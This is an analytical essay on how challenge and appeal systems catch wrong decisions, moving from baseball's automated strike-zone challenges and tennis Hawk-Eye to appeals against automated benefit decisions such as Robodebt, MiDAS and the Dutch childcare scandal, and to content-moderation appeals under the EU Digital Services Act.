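The system's reading replaces the umpire's call, however close the pitch was. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, by UmpScorecards, a group that grades umpires, treats the system as a formal redefinition of a strike. Before 2026, umpires had some discretion over the exact edge of the zone, and it was unclear whether the zone was a flat rectangle or had depth. The zone now has exact edges that no umpire can see. The cameras have a measurement error, but MLB, like tennis and unlike cricket, leaves no margin within which the umpire's call stands. An umpire who disagrees with the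 reading has no better evidence to offer.

### What a failed challenge costs

A team that loses a challenge may miss it later. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* puts that cost at 0.2 runs in its formula for how confident a player should be. Let q be the chance that the challenge succeeds and V the number of runs a reversal is worth. A challenge is worthwhile if qV > 0.2(1 − q), which gives

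q > 0.2 / (0.2 + V).

The player needs to be only 40% sure if a reversal is worth 0.3 runs, but 80% sure if it is worth 0.05 runs. The formula has the same form as the last section's threshold for reversing a call, but here a team weighs only its own losses.

Players should therefore win a smaller share of their challenges when more is at stake, and Baseball Reference's count of 4,452 challenges broadly fits this. On the first pitch to a batter, 58.9% of challenges succeeded. With three balls and two strikes, when the call either puts the batter out or sends him to first base, 38.3% did. An unused challenge also loses value as the game nears its end. Teams that still had both challenges won 60.2% of their challenges in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth. Umpires are unlikely to improve that much in eight innings, so players had probably become more willing to gamble.

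The overturn rate also depends on who challenges. Players made 10,557 challenges over the full season and won 5,686 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026).

| Who challenged | First three weeks (CBS Sports) | Up to June (Baseball Reference) | Full season (Associated Press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 60% | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 47% | 47.4% | 49% |
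| Pitchers | 48% | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 54% of 1,050 | 53.3% of 4,452 | 54% of 10,557 |

Catchers crouch directly behind the plate, while pitchers are more than 50 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives. Pitchers' percentages are based on small samples, with only 21 challenges in the first three weeks and 92 by June. Batters have a reasonable view but sometimes challenge out of frustration. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* reports a similar gap in the 2025 trial in Triple-A, the highest minor league, where batters won 45% of their challenges and the fielding side won nearly 55%.

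Players' challenges succeeded more often in the first two rounds of the 2026 playoffs. Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, counted 71 successes in 121 challenges (59%). Batters succeeded in 29 of 51 (57%). With so few challenges, chance alone could explain both increases.

### Overturned calls and wrong calls

In the first three weeks of the season, players challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls, and 54% of those challenges succeeded. Review therefore changed about 0.026 × 0.54 = 1.4% of calls. The umpires' error rate is higher than 1.4%, which omits every mistake that nobody challenged, and far lower than 54%, because players choose to challenge calls they believe are wrong.

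Finding the error rate requires grading the unchallenged calls as well. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* did this for 2025, the last season without challenges, and found that umpires got 92.83% of calls right and 7.17% wrong, or 10.9 wrong calls a game. In 2026 players made 4.35 challenges a game and overturned about 2.34 calls. If umpires made as many mistakes as in 2025, the challenges caught 2.34 / 10.9, or about 21%, of them.

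That estimate combines two seasons, and the definition of a strike changed between them. UmpScorecards expected the machine's zone to lower umpires' measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. Adding that to the FanGraphs error rate gives about 11.7 mistakes a game and lowers the share caught to 20%. But the Dodgers manager Dave Roberts told an interviewer that umpires "bear down" more because nobody wants to be embarrassed. If that cut their mistakes by a tenth, the share would be 24%. On any of these assumptions, at least three-quarters of wrong calls stood.

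The limit on challenges is only one reason missed calls go unchallenged. In about 35% of the team performances that Baseball Reference counted, the team made at most one challenge, so it finished with at least one left. Most missed calls are also hard to see, and a player who cannot tell that a call was wrong has no reason to challenge it, even if his team has challenges left. Called Third's *anatomy of a missed call* identifies a half-inch band in which umpires were right only 60.1% of the time. FanGraphs found that in 2025 umpires were right on 99.73% of pitches more than a ball's width from the edge of the zone, and missed only one every four games.

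Overturn rates are also a poor way to compare officials. Suppose one umpire gets 15 of 150 calls wrong, and players challenge ten of his calls and win five. Another gets six of 150 wrong, and players challenge three and win all three. The second umpire is much more accurate, although his overturn rate is 100% and the first umpire's is 50%. UmpScorecards avoids this problem by grading every call as the umpire first made it.

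An agency that publishes only its appeal results leaves the same gap. If it makes 100,000 decisions, receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 500, its overturn rate is 50%, but review has changed 0.5% of its decisions. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, anything from 0.5% to 99.5% of the original decisions could have been wrong. To narrow that range, the agency has to draw a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, and decide them all afresh. If it found 28 errors in a sample of 400, it could estimate an error rate of 7%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

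Baseball can do this easily because cameras track every pitch. According to UmpScorecards' *Accuracy and Expected Stats*, the group's copy of the automated strike zone matched the official ruling on more than 99.5% of about 1,600 challenged pitches. A benefits agency has no comparable record of the right answers, so its staff would have to investigate each sampled case.

### Tennis umpires under review

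The prospect of review can also change the first decision. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) studied 698 men's tennis matches from the period when the professional tour introduced Hawk-Eye challenges. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when it failed. In 109 of the matches, Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball bounced, but players could not yet use it to challenge a call. The researchers compared umpires' mistakes in those matches with those in the 589 played under review, taking Hawk-Eye's reading as correct.

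Before review, the umpires and line judges got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line. The researchers estimate that review reduced this rate by 8%, or 1.1 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant once they controlled for the ball's distance from the line, its speed and the state of the match.

The evidence that the kind of mistake changed is stronger. For balls within 20 mm of the line, umpires called "in" 42.8% of the time before review was introduced and 49% afterwards. The paper reports this as a 12.6% rise, but relative to 42.8% it is about 14.5%. Umpires became more likely to call a ball in when it was just out, and less likely to call a ball out when it was just in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the mistake rate rose by 34%, or 8.5 percentage points.

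Almog and colleagues explain the shift by what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpire wrongly called the ball in, the point ends and the challenger wins it. If he wrongly called it out, he has stopped a rally that nobody can restart, and he must either order a replay or award the point. That decision often angers a player, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake on a large screen.

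The researchers built a model in which umpires choose how attentive to be and how sure they must be before calling a ball out. They estimated that under review umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. If umpires had previously cared equally about wrongly calling balls in and wrongly calling them out, this would raise the certainty they needed to call a ball out from 50% to about 58%.

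This apparent new bias may have corrected an old one. Before review, 51.6% of the balls within 20 mm of the line were in, but umpires called only 42.8% in. Under review, 51.1% were in and umpires called 49% in. The earlier tendency to call balls out also fits the Hawk-Eye makers' claim about fast balls that skid off the line.

Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reports, however, that mistakes on close serves rose by 22.9%. The researchers suggest that umpires were already watching serves as carefully as they could, so extra vigilance could not offset the shift towards calling balls in. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, stressed that the final decisions were still far better than before, because Hawk-Eye corrected many of the remaining mistakes. But Hawk-Eye could correct a wrong "in" call only if the player noticed it and chose to challenge.

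The psychological explanation is also less secure than the shift itself. The researchers inferred the cost of being overruled from the umpires' calls and did not measure embarrassment. An umpire who felt none might still let a doubtful rally continue, because a challenge can correct a wrong "in" call more cleanly than a wrong "out" call. Football officials delay a flag for a similar reason. The study mostly compares earlier tournaments with later ones, and its data included too few later matches without review to serve as a control group. Other changes over those years could have contributed, although a senior official told the researchers that the pool of umpires and their training had stayed much the same.

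In 2025, before the challenge system began, MLB reduced the margin of error it allowed when grading umpires. FanGraphs found that umpires then called more balls. Their overall accuracy reached a record high, but their accuracy on pitches inside the strike zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. Officials evidently respond to how their work is checked, even when the checking isn't public. A caseworker whose supervisor looks only for overpayments has a similar reason to refuse doubtful claims.

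### Who can afford to lose a challenge

Limiting challenges works well in baseball because a team makes hundreds of them over 162 games, and each usually has a small effect. The Associated Press reports that the Cincinnati Reds gained the most from challenges in 2026, a net 16.8 runs, and that Cleveland lost the most, 13.4. Both figures are about a tenth of a run per game, and Cleveland still reached the playoffs. Players also learn within seconds whether they were right. Yankees manager Aaron Boone compared the skill of challenging to "a new muscle for players to learn".

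A person whose benefit has stopped may only once have to choose whether to appeal. Suppose she has a 30% chance of recovering $3,000, and the agency charges $300 if she loses. Her expected gain is 0.3 × $3,000 − 0.7 × $300 = $690. An organisation with hundreds of similar cases would appeal every time, because the wins would cover the losses. She has a 70% chance of losing $300 that she may need for food, and no later case in which to win it back. If she gives up because she has no savings, the agency's decision stands, whatever the merits of her case.

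A claimant is also worse placed than a catcher to judge her chances. The catcher has just watched the pitch, but the claimant may not know which income figure a program used until after she has appealed. An adviser who has seen many similar cases can help her estimate the odds, but she still bears the risk herself unless somebody else agrees to pay if she loses.

A limit on the number of failed appeals would be harsher than a fee. If an agency allowed one failed appeal a year, a claimant who lost a dispute over $40 in March could not contest the loss of her whole benefit in June. The limit would most hurt people with a false entry in their records, since the same entry can cause repeated wrong decisions. Letting claimants keep their appeal when they win helps only if the first reviewer finds the false entry. If that reviewer misses it, the claimant has no appeal left for the next wrong decision.

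Rationing challenges is easier to defend for a company that sends an agency thousands of invoices a year, some of which a program rejects. The company can check the rejections against its records, contest the strongest cases and accept the losses on the rest. A limit on failed challenges gives it a reason to choose carefully without threatening its survival.

An agency can follow baseball in not penalizing individuals for successful challenges, without adopting its limit on failed ones. It can refund any costs when a claimant wins and charge nothing when she loses an appeal made in good faith. It can control the number of full hearings by using a quick preliminary check of the kind Shavell describes and by refusing repeat appeals without new evidence or argument.

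## Appeals against automated benefit decisions

Taking a benefit dispute to Australia's social security tribunal is free, but Carney (2026) calculated in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only about one in 2,000 debts from the Robodebt scheme reached it. The scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The agency, then called the Department of Human Services, compared tax records with past benefit payments and demanded money from people whose figures did not match. The debts had no legal basis. In 2023, a royal commission, which is a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on how they had gone uncorrected for so long.

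### How an average became a debt

Working-age benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often had only one total for a whole year or a long period of employment. The department's program divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150. A student earns $1,560 in each of ten fortnights and claims no benefit. She has no work for the other 16 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $600 in each. The program averages her annual earnings of $15,600 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $600 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (600 − 150) = $375. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $225 for each of the 16 fortnights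 and bills her for $3,600, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide part of a real debt. If the same student had claimed benefits during the ten fortnights she worked and concealed her wages, she would owe all $6,000 she received. The program would calculate a debt of only 10 × $225 = $2,250. An annual average does not measure fortnightly entitlement unless a person's earnings are steady, so it can overstate or understate a debt.

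The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out on the Austaxpolicy blog that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. The assumption of stable incomes is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department already held data that contradicted this assumption, according to Carney.

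### Who had to prove the debt

A government agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked recipients to explain the mismatch, mostly through a website, and applied the average if they did not produce better figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11. Some people therefore needed payslips that were several years old, from employers that might have closed.

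Many people did not answer. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions recipients who could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on the department's files were supposed to exclude vulnerable people or get them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. Private debt collectors then pursued some of the recipients.

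The department in effect gave its average the benefit of the doubt that a football referee's call receives. A referee has at least watched the tackle, whereas nobody in the department had any information about the student's income in a particular fortnight, even after she failed to reply. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt, against Deanna Amato, unlawful. Carney faults the department for using averages in place of actual income, reversing the burden of proof and applying the wrong standard of proof, which together left the debts with no evidence to support them.

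### About 210 rulings against the scheme

The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) had been reaching the same conclusion since 2017. The AAT decided benefit cases afresh, on both the facts and the law, and about 210 of its first-tier decisions went against Robodebt. Carney, a law professor, made some of the earliest of these decisions as a tribunal member, so he is describing events he took part in.

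Each ruling helped the person who had appealed. But first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons, while an appeal to the second tier would have been public. The government appealed none of the 210 rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. By accepting each defeat as final, the department avoided a binding ruling on the general question.

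Even inside the department, the rulings did not circulate widely. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Recipients had to complete a review decided by her staff before they could go to the tribunal.

Internal review had two stages. The original decision-maker first reconsidered the decision, a step no statute required, and then a separate review officer examined it. The department also delayed making the formal decision that a recipient needed before she could appeal externally, so people who complained could spend months corresponding with it without ever getting a decision they could appeal.

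Carney's rate of one in 2,000 implies about 400 external reviews out of 794,000 debts. Even if the tribunal had cancelled every debt it reviewed, 99.95% of the debts would still have stood. The tribunal found the shared error quite early and repeatedly, but it could not apply that finding to anyone who had not appealed.

### The bill, and the reforms so far

The scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. These totals come from the later court settlement and are higher than those in *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report. That report counted debts of A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people and said the government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A first class-action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A second, which the Federal Court approved in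 June 2026, brought the total to about A$2.4 billion.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that experts can check them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems, and a rule against recovering a debt under review or in dispute unless a law expressly allows it. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected the Commission's further call to repeal the secrecy exemption for cabinet documents. The workings of a future scheme could therefore still be kept secret.

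The tribunal reforms are the most complete. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the AAT. It can publish important first-tier rulings, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body the government has revived. A department then has three months to report what it has done, but it does not have to correct the fault. By the end of July 2025 the tribunal had finalised more than 4,000 social security cases but published only 104 social security decisions.

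The first referral concerned another shared error. For years, Services Australia's computers had wrongly allocated wages earned over a fortnight that overlapped two benefit fortnights, which produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Most of the errors were small, but they built up over many fortnights. The tribunal's president reported the problem in December 2024, about two months after the tribunal opened. The Council declined to hold an inquiry, and Parliament settled the matter in 2025 with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme.

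A more worrying case is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically suspends or cancels payments to jobseekers who miss their obligations. In April 2022 the law changed to let officials choose whether to cancel, but the system kept cancelling payments as if they had no choice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the fault. No tribunal case had revealed it. The department has since promised that a public servant will always take part in decisions to impose these penalties. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe penalties would resume in the last week of October 2026. The department pointed to IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

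Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025, and in July 2026 ministers promised to develop a framework. On 7 September an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and explanations and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. From 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs for significant decisions, but need not explain how the programs work. Amendments to the disability insurance law are meant to go further, so that each person is told when a computer program decided their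 case.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan made a similar averaging mistake before Australia did. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for people who had collected benefits while working. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread each total evenly over the weeks. Someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have earned wages while collecting them.

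The agency sent such people a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often posted the questions only to an online account, which people who had stopped claiming had no reason to open. If they did not reply within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud, and they then had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

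Here the deadlines caused most of the harm. The finding became final after 30 days, and many people first learned of it when money went missing. On appeal, a judge would have decided the case afresh and required the agency to prove fraud, but people who did not know about the finding could not use that protection.

Under pressure from lawsuits and legislators, the agency re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, whether or not anyone had appealed. In 40,195 of them no person had been involved, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. These are error rates for the first decisions, of the kind that an overturn rate cannot supply. They do not prove that a human check would have halved the errors, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. They do show that having a person somewhere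 in the process left a great many false accusations in place. (A wrong finding of fraud did not always mean that the person owed nothing, since some people had been overpaid through an honest mistake.)

The agency also relied on deadlines in court, arguing in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit for suing began to run when the state took the claimants' property, not when it issued its notices. In 2022 the court decided, by four votes to three, that they could seek damages for a breach of their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

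### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch parents appealed against decisions to recover childcare benefit, but for years the courts rejected their appeals. From 2013, the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a risk model to select applications for checking. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but they did not know what had produced the scores, so they could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. The decisions were AI-assisted, in that officials used the model to select whom to investigate but decided themselves what to recover.

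The recovery rule turned small faults into large debts. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays €8,000 and the parents owe the other €2,000, but they can prove paying only €1,500. Proven costs are then €9,500. If the benefit covers 80% of proven costs, the parents are entitled to 0.8 × €9,500 = €7,600 and should return €400. The tax authority instead held that parents who had not paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would demand all €8,000.

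The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that reading and held that the statute did not allow the authority to recover less. Lower courts that tried to soften the result risked reversal. Even if an appeal established that the parents had paid €1,500, they still owed the same amount. The judges were independent and could examine the facts, but they shared the authority's misinterpretation of the law, and every unsuccessful appeal reinforced it.

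On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had shown, and had to consider whether full recovery would be disproportionate. The relevant wording of the statute had not changed. Two years later the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long.

A better interpretation was not enough for parents whose cases had already closed. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned the next month, and the state set up a scheme to pay at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified. Reopening so many final decisions took special legislation and years of work, and it could not undo the evictions and broken families that the debts had contributed to.

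Carney, who also draws on the Dutch affair, doubts that individual appeals can keep up with automated systems. Robodebt could generate 20,000 debts in a week, as many as staff had calculated by hand in a year. His objection is strongest where one rule is wrong for everybody. It is weaker where decisions are wrong for separate reasons, such as a misread medical report, because somebody has to look at each case anyway.

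### An ordinary appeal in the United Kingdom

Most benefit appeals are of that second, more ordinary kind. In the United Kingdom, a claimant who disagrees with a decision usually has a month to ask the department to look at it again, which is called mandatory reconsideration. If the department upholds its decision, she has another month to appeal to an independent tribunal, free of charge. The tribunal makes the decision again, rather than just reviewing whether the official's decision was reasonable. It considers the claimant's circumstances at the date of the original decision, and she can bring new evidence about them.

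Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports that tribunals in Northern Ireland decided 3,258 appeals between April 2025 and March 2026 and allowed 1,737, or 53%. Claimants did far better if they had an oral hearing than if the tribunal decided on the papers alone.

| Benefit | Allowed after an oral hearing | Allowed on the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Independence Payment (disability) | 67% of 1,572 | 42% of 206 |
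| Universal Credit (low income) | 44% of 645 | 14% of 170 |
| Employment and Support Allowance (sickness) | 53% of 192 | 10% of 42 |
| All benefits | 58% of 2,778 | 25% of 480 |

Disability claimants win most often and also ask for oral hearings most often, which widens the overall gap in success rates between oral hearings and paper decisions. But the gap within each benefit is still at least 24 percentage points. Law Centre NI suggests that a tribunal can get answers in person that it would never get from a file. People who choose a paper decision may also have weaker cases or less help preparing them, so a hearing would probably not raise everyone's chances by the full amount.

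Representation makes a similar difference. Law Centre NI recorded a 61% success rate in Universal Credit appeals when a representative attended and 22% when the claimant had none. Advisers may prefer to take on strong cases, which would explain some of the gap. Little is known about how claimants without an adviser experience the process. The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026), which studied digital tribunals in England and Wales, relied on advisers and representatives and did not interview appellants.

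Most of these decisions were not fully automated. An official decides a disability claim, usually after reading a health professional's assessment. Universal Credit uses software to calculate monthly payments, but many of the disputes are about matters that staff decided. The Northern Irish figures therefore do not measure the error rate of software, but they do show how much a reviewer may learn by speaking to the person, which running the same program again would not reveal.

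The four routes compare as follows, using the features from the opening section.

| Feature | Robodebt, 2015–19 | MiDAS, 2013–15 | Dutch childcare benefit, before October 2019 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The recipient, after a formal decision | The claimant | The parent | The claimant |
| Deadline | Internal reviews had a 49-day target, which the department often missed | 10 days to answer questions, 30 to appeal | Six weeks at each stage | One month at each stage |
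| Reasons and evidence | Method secret; recipient had to find old payslips | Notice often only in an online account | Parents often did not know what proof was missing | Department's papers, new evidence, usually a hearing on request |
| Reviewer | Department twice, then a tribunal | Agency, then a judge | Tax authority, then the courts | Department, then a tribunal |
| Threshold for overturning | None at the tribunal, which decided afresh | None before the judge; agency had to prove fraud | Courts could correct facts but not reduce the recovery | None at the tribunal, which decides afresh |
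| Effect while pending | Recovery could continue | Collection could begin once the finding was final | An objection did not by itself stop recovery | Depends on the benefit |
| Remedy | Cancel or recalculate the debt | Cancel the finding | Annul an unlawful decision | A new decision in place of the old |
| Reach | One recipient; ruling unpublished | One claimant, until the agency re-examined all findings | The highest court's reading governed every case | One claimant; higher tribunals set precedents on law |

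Of the four, the United Kingdom has the best procedure for an individual claimant, but a successful appeal there does hardly more to correct the same error in other cases than one did under Robodebt. Carney cites research by the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever, who found that feedback loops for reporting systemic errors to the department are "virtually non-existent".

### Living without the money

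On 1 April 2026, 4,821 appeals were waiting in Northern Ireland, 11% more than a year earlier. Tribunals had decided 3,258 appeals in the previous twelve months, and claimants had withdrawn 653. At that combined rate, clearing the existing queue alone would take almost 15 months. A claimant who wins after such a wait receives arrears, but does not get back a flat she lost while waiting.

This point was central to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments until it had given her a hearing, because someone eligible for welfare may have nothing else to live on while she waits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability insurance benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the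 government, much the same quantities as in the simple model of review described earlier. The majority thought disability benefits less critical because they do not depend on financial need. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that George Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after his benefits stopped, and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

An extra stage of review can cut off a claimant's payments, as it did in Britain. People refused Employment and Support Allowance because the Department for Work and Pensions considers them fit for work can usually receive a basic rate while they appeal to a tribunal. When the government required them to ask the department to reconsider before they could appeal, they could not receive this rate until the department had reconsidered, which it had no deadline to do. In 2020 the High Court in London held that the requirement unlawfully obstructed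 these claimants' access to a tribunal.

An agency can also use the earlier one-in-six threshold for restoring a stopped benefit to help decide whether to keep paying during an appeal. In Northern Ireland, even Universal Credit appeals, the least successful of the three main kinds, succeeded 38% of the time overall. This figure is only a rough guide because many of those appeals were about new claims or the size of an award, where there was no existing payment to protect.

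Guaranteed payment would also give claimants with no real case a reason to appeal and to delay the appeal, so the success rate would fall. The agency could respond by deciding hopeless appeals quickly. It should be more reluctant to demand the money back from people who lose, because the prospect of a large debt would deter some people with good cases from appealing. Alleged overpayments are easier to deal with because the agency can wait to collect the money, as the Australian Commission recommended.

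Few people appeal, for reasons that include fear and fatigue, but some of those reasons may now be weakening. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) observes that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A program that drafts an appeal in minutes removes part of the burden that kept Robodebt's victims from appealing. But it will not find a missing payslip, and if tribunals get no more staff, the people it helps will wait longer for a decision.

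### Removing the appeal in Alberta

A government can also deal with appeals by abolishing them. In Alberta, a Citizens Appeal Panel has reviewed decisions on Assured Income for the Severely Handicapped (AISH), the Canadian province's main disability benefit. *The Appeal Process That Caught 1 in 3 Errors* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group The Alberta Disability System Breakdown, uses the government's open data to show that the panel reversed or varied 1,218 of 3,218 decisions between April 2021 and March 2025, or 38%. The rate is 41% if the 215 appeals that people abandoned are excluded.

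According to the group, Bill 12, which the province passed in December 2025, removes the panel's power over medical eligibility. Existing recipients were to move to a new programme, the Alberta Disability Assistance Program, on 1 July 2026 unless a medical review panel, whose decision is final, found that they qualified to stay on AISH. The group claims in its headline that no appeal rights remain under the new programme, but its explanation covers only medical eligibility. Canadian courts can still review whether such a decision was lawful, which is a much narrower question than whether the person is too disabled to work.

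The paper wrongly treats the overturn rate as the error rate for all the government's decisions. But the figures show that an independent panel disagreed with the government in well over a third of the disputes that reached it. The group is also right that a person wrongly moved in July gains nothing from being able to reapply if her condition gets worse.

The group's paper gives no indication that software makes these medical decisions. The best argument for making them final is that a panel of medical experts is better placed to decide than a general appeal body, and sports tribunals use the same argument for referees. Doctors may judge a diagnosis better, but the claimant knows what she can do on an ordinary day, and the medical panel may have an incomplete file. In Northern Ireland, among appeals that a tribunal hears in person, claimants win disability appeals most often.

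## Appeals against content moderation decisions

The European Union was creating new ways to appeal online platforms' decisions while Alberta was removing an appeal. Content moderation means enforcing the law and a platform's own rules on what users post, advertise or sell. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, a user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court.

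### From the statement of reasons to the courts

Article 17 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to explain its decision when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. This statement of reasons must give the facts, the law or rule applied, any use of software to find the content or make the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms do not have to send one for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as spam.

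Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Although the first decision can be fully automated, qualified staff must supervise the answer to a complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means to reach it. That wording could still allow a program to draft each answer and an employee to approve it after a glance. In January 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban on fully automated answers (Arimont, 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

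A human reviewer also needs something new to consider. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, denies breaching the Act.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The wording does not require them to complain to the platform first. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. According to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), legislators made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would privatise the courts' work. In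 an interview with Tech Policy Press (2025), the researcher Paddy Leerssen compared the outcome to an advisory decision.

| | Complaint to the platform | Out-of-court body | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | At least six months | Not fixed in Article 21 | National law |
| Time to decide | "Timely", with no fixed limit | 90 days, or up to 180 if highly complex | National law |
| Cost to the user | Free | Free or a nominal fee | Court and legal costs, under national law |
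| Reviewer | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | A certified independent body | A judge |
| Binding on the platform | Yes, since the platform makes the decision | No | Yes |

A user can go to court at any stage. None of these articles requires a platform to restore a post or account during a review, so the first decision normally remains in effect.

### How many users appeal

Platforms send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. It shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Many of the decisions have little to do with speech, since unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules are among the three most reported violations.

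In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the complaints in the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and found 45.3 million internal complaints with a known outcome. Google Search recorded another 17.8 million but did not disclose the results. Compared with 3.8 billion decisions, these 63.1 million complaints imply an appeal rate of about 1.7%. This is a rough estimate because the two counts cover different periods and sets of platforms, and because some complaints are about content that a platform left up, which produces no statement of reasons.

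Users who appeal often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions within platforms by February 2026, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In Maynard's figures for late 2025, the share is 39.1%, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. A marketplace may restore a listing once the seller supplies a missing document, so a reversal does not always mean the first decision was careless. These rates also leave out mistakes that nobody challenged, as do reversal rates for umpires' calls.

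Out-of-court bodies received only 14,989 disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Of the 7,770 they decided, 85.5% went against the platform. This figure may overstate how often the platforms' original decisions were wrong, because a body can decide against a platform without seeing the disputed post.

### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It examines whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that a trust connected with Meta's Oversight Board paid the centre's start-up costs, and that platforms now pay the centre a fee for each case.

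Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform to send the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision in the user's favour. The Centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records 10,285 decisions, nearly three-quarters of them defaults.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
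| Platform overturned after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Platform upheld after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |
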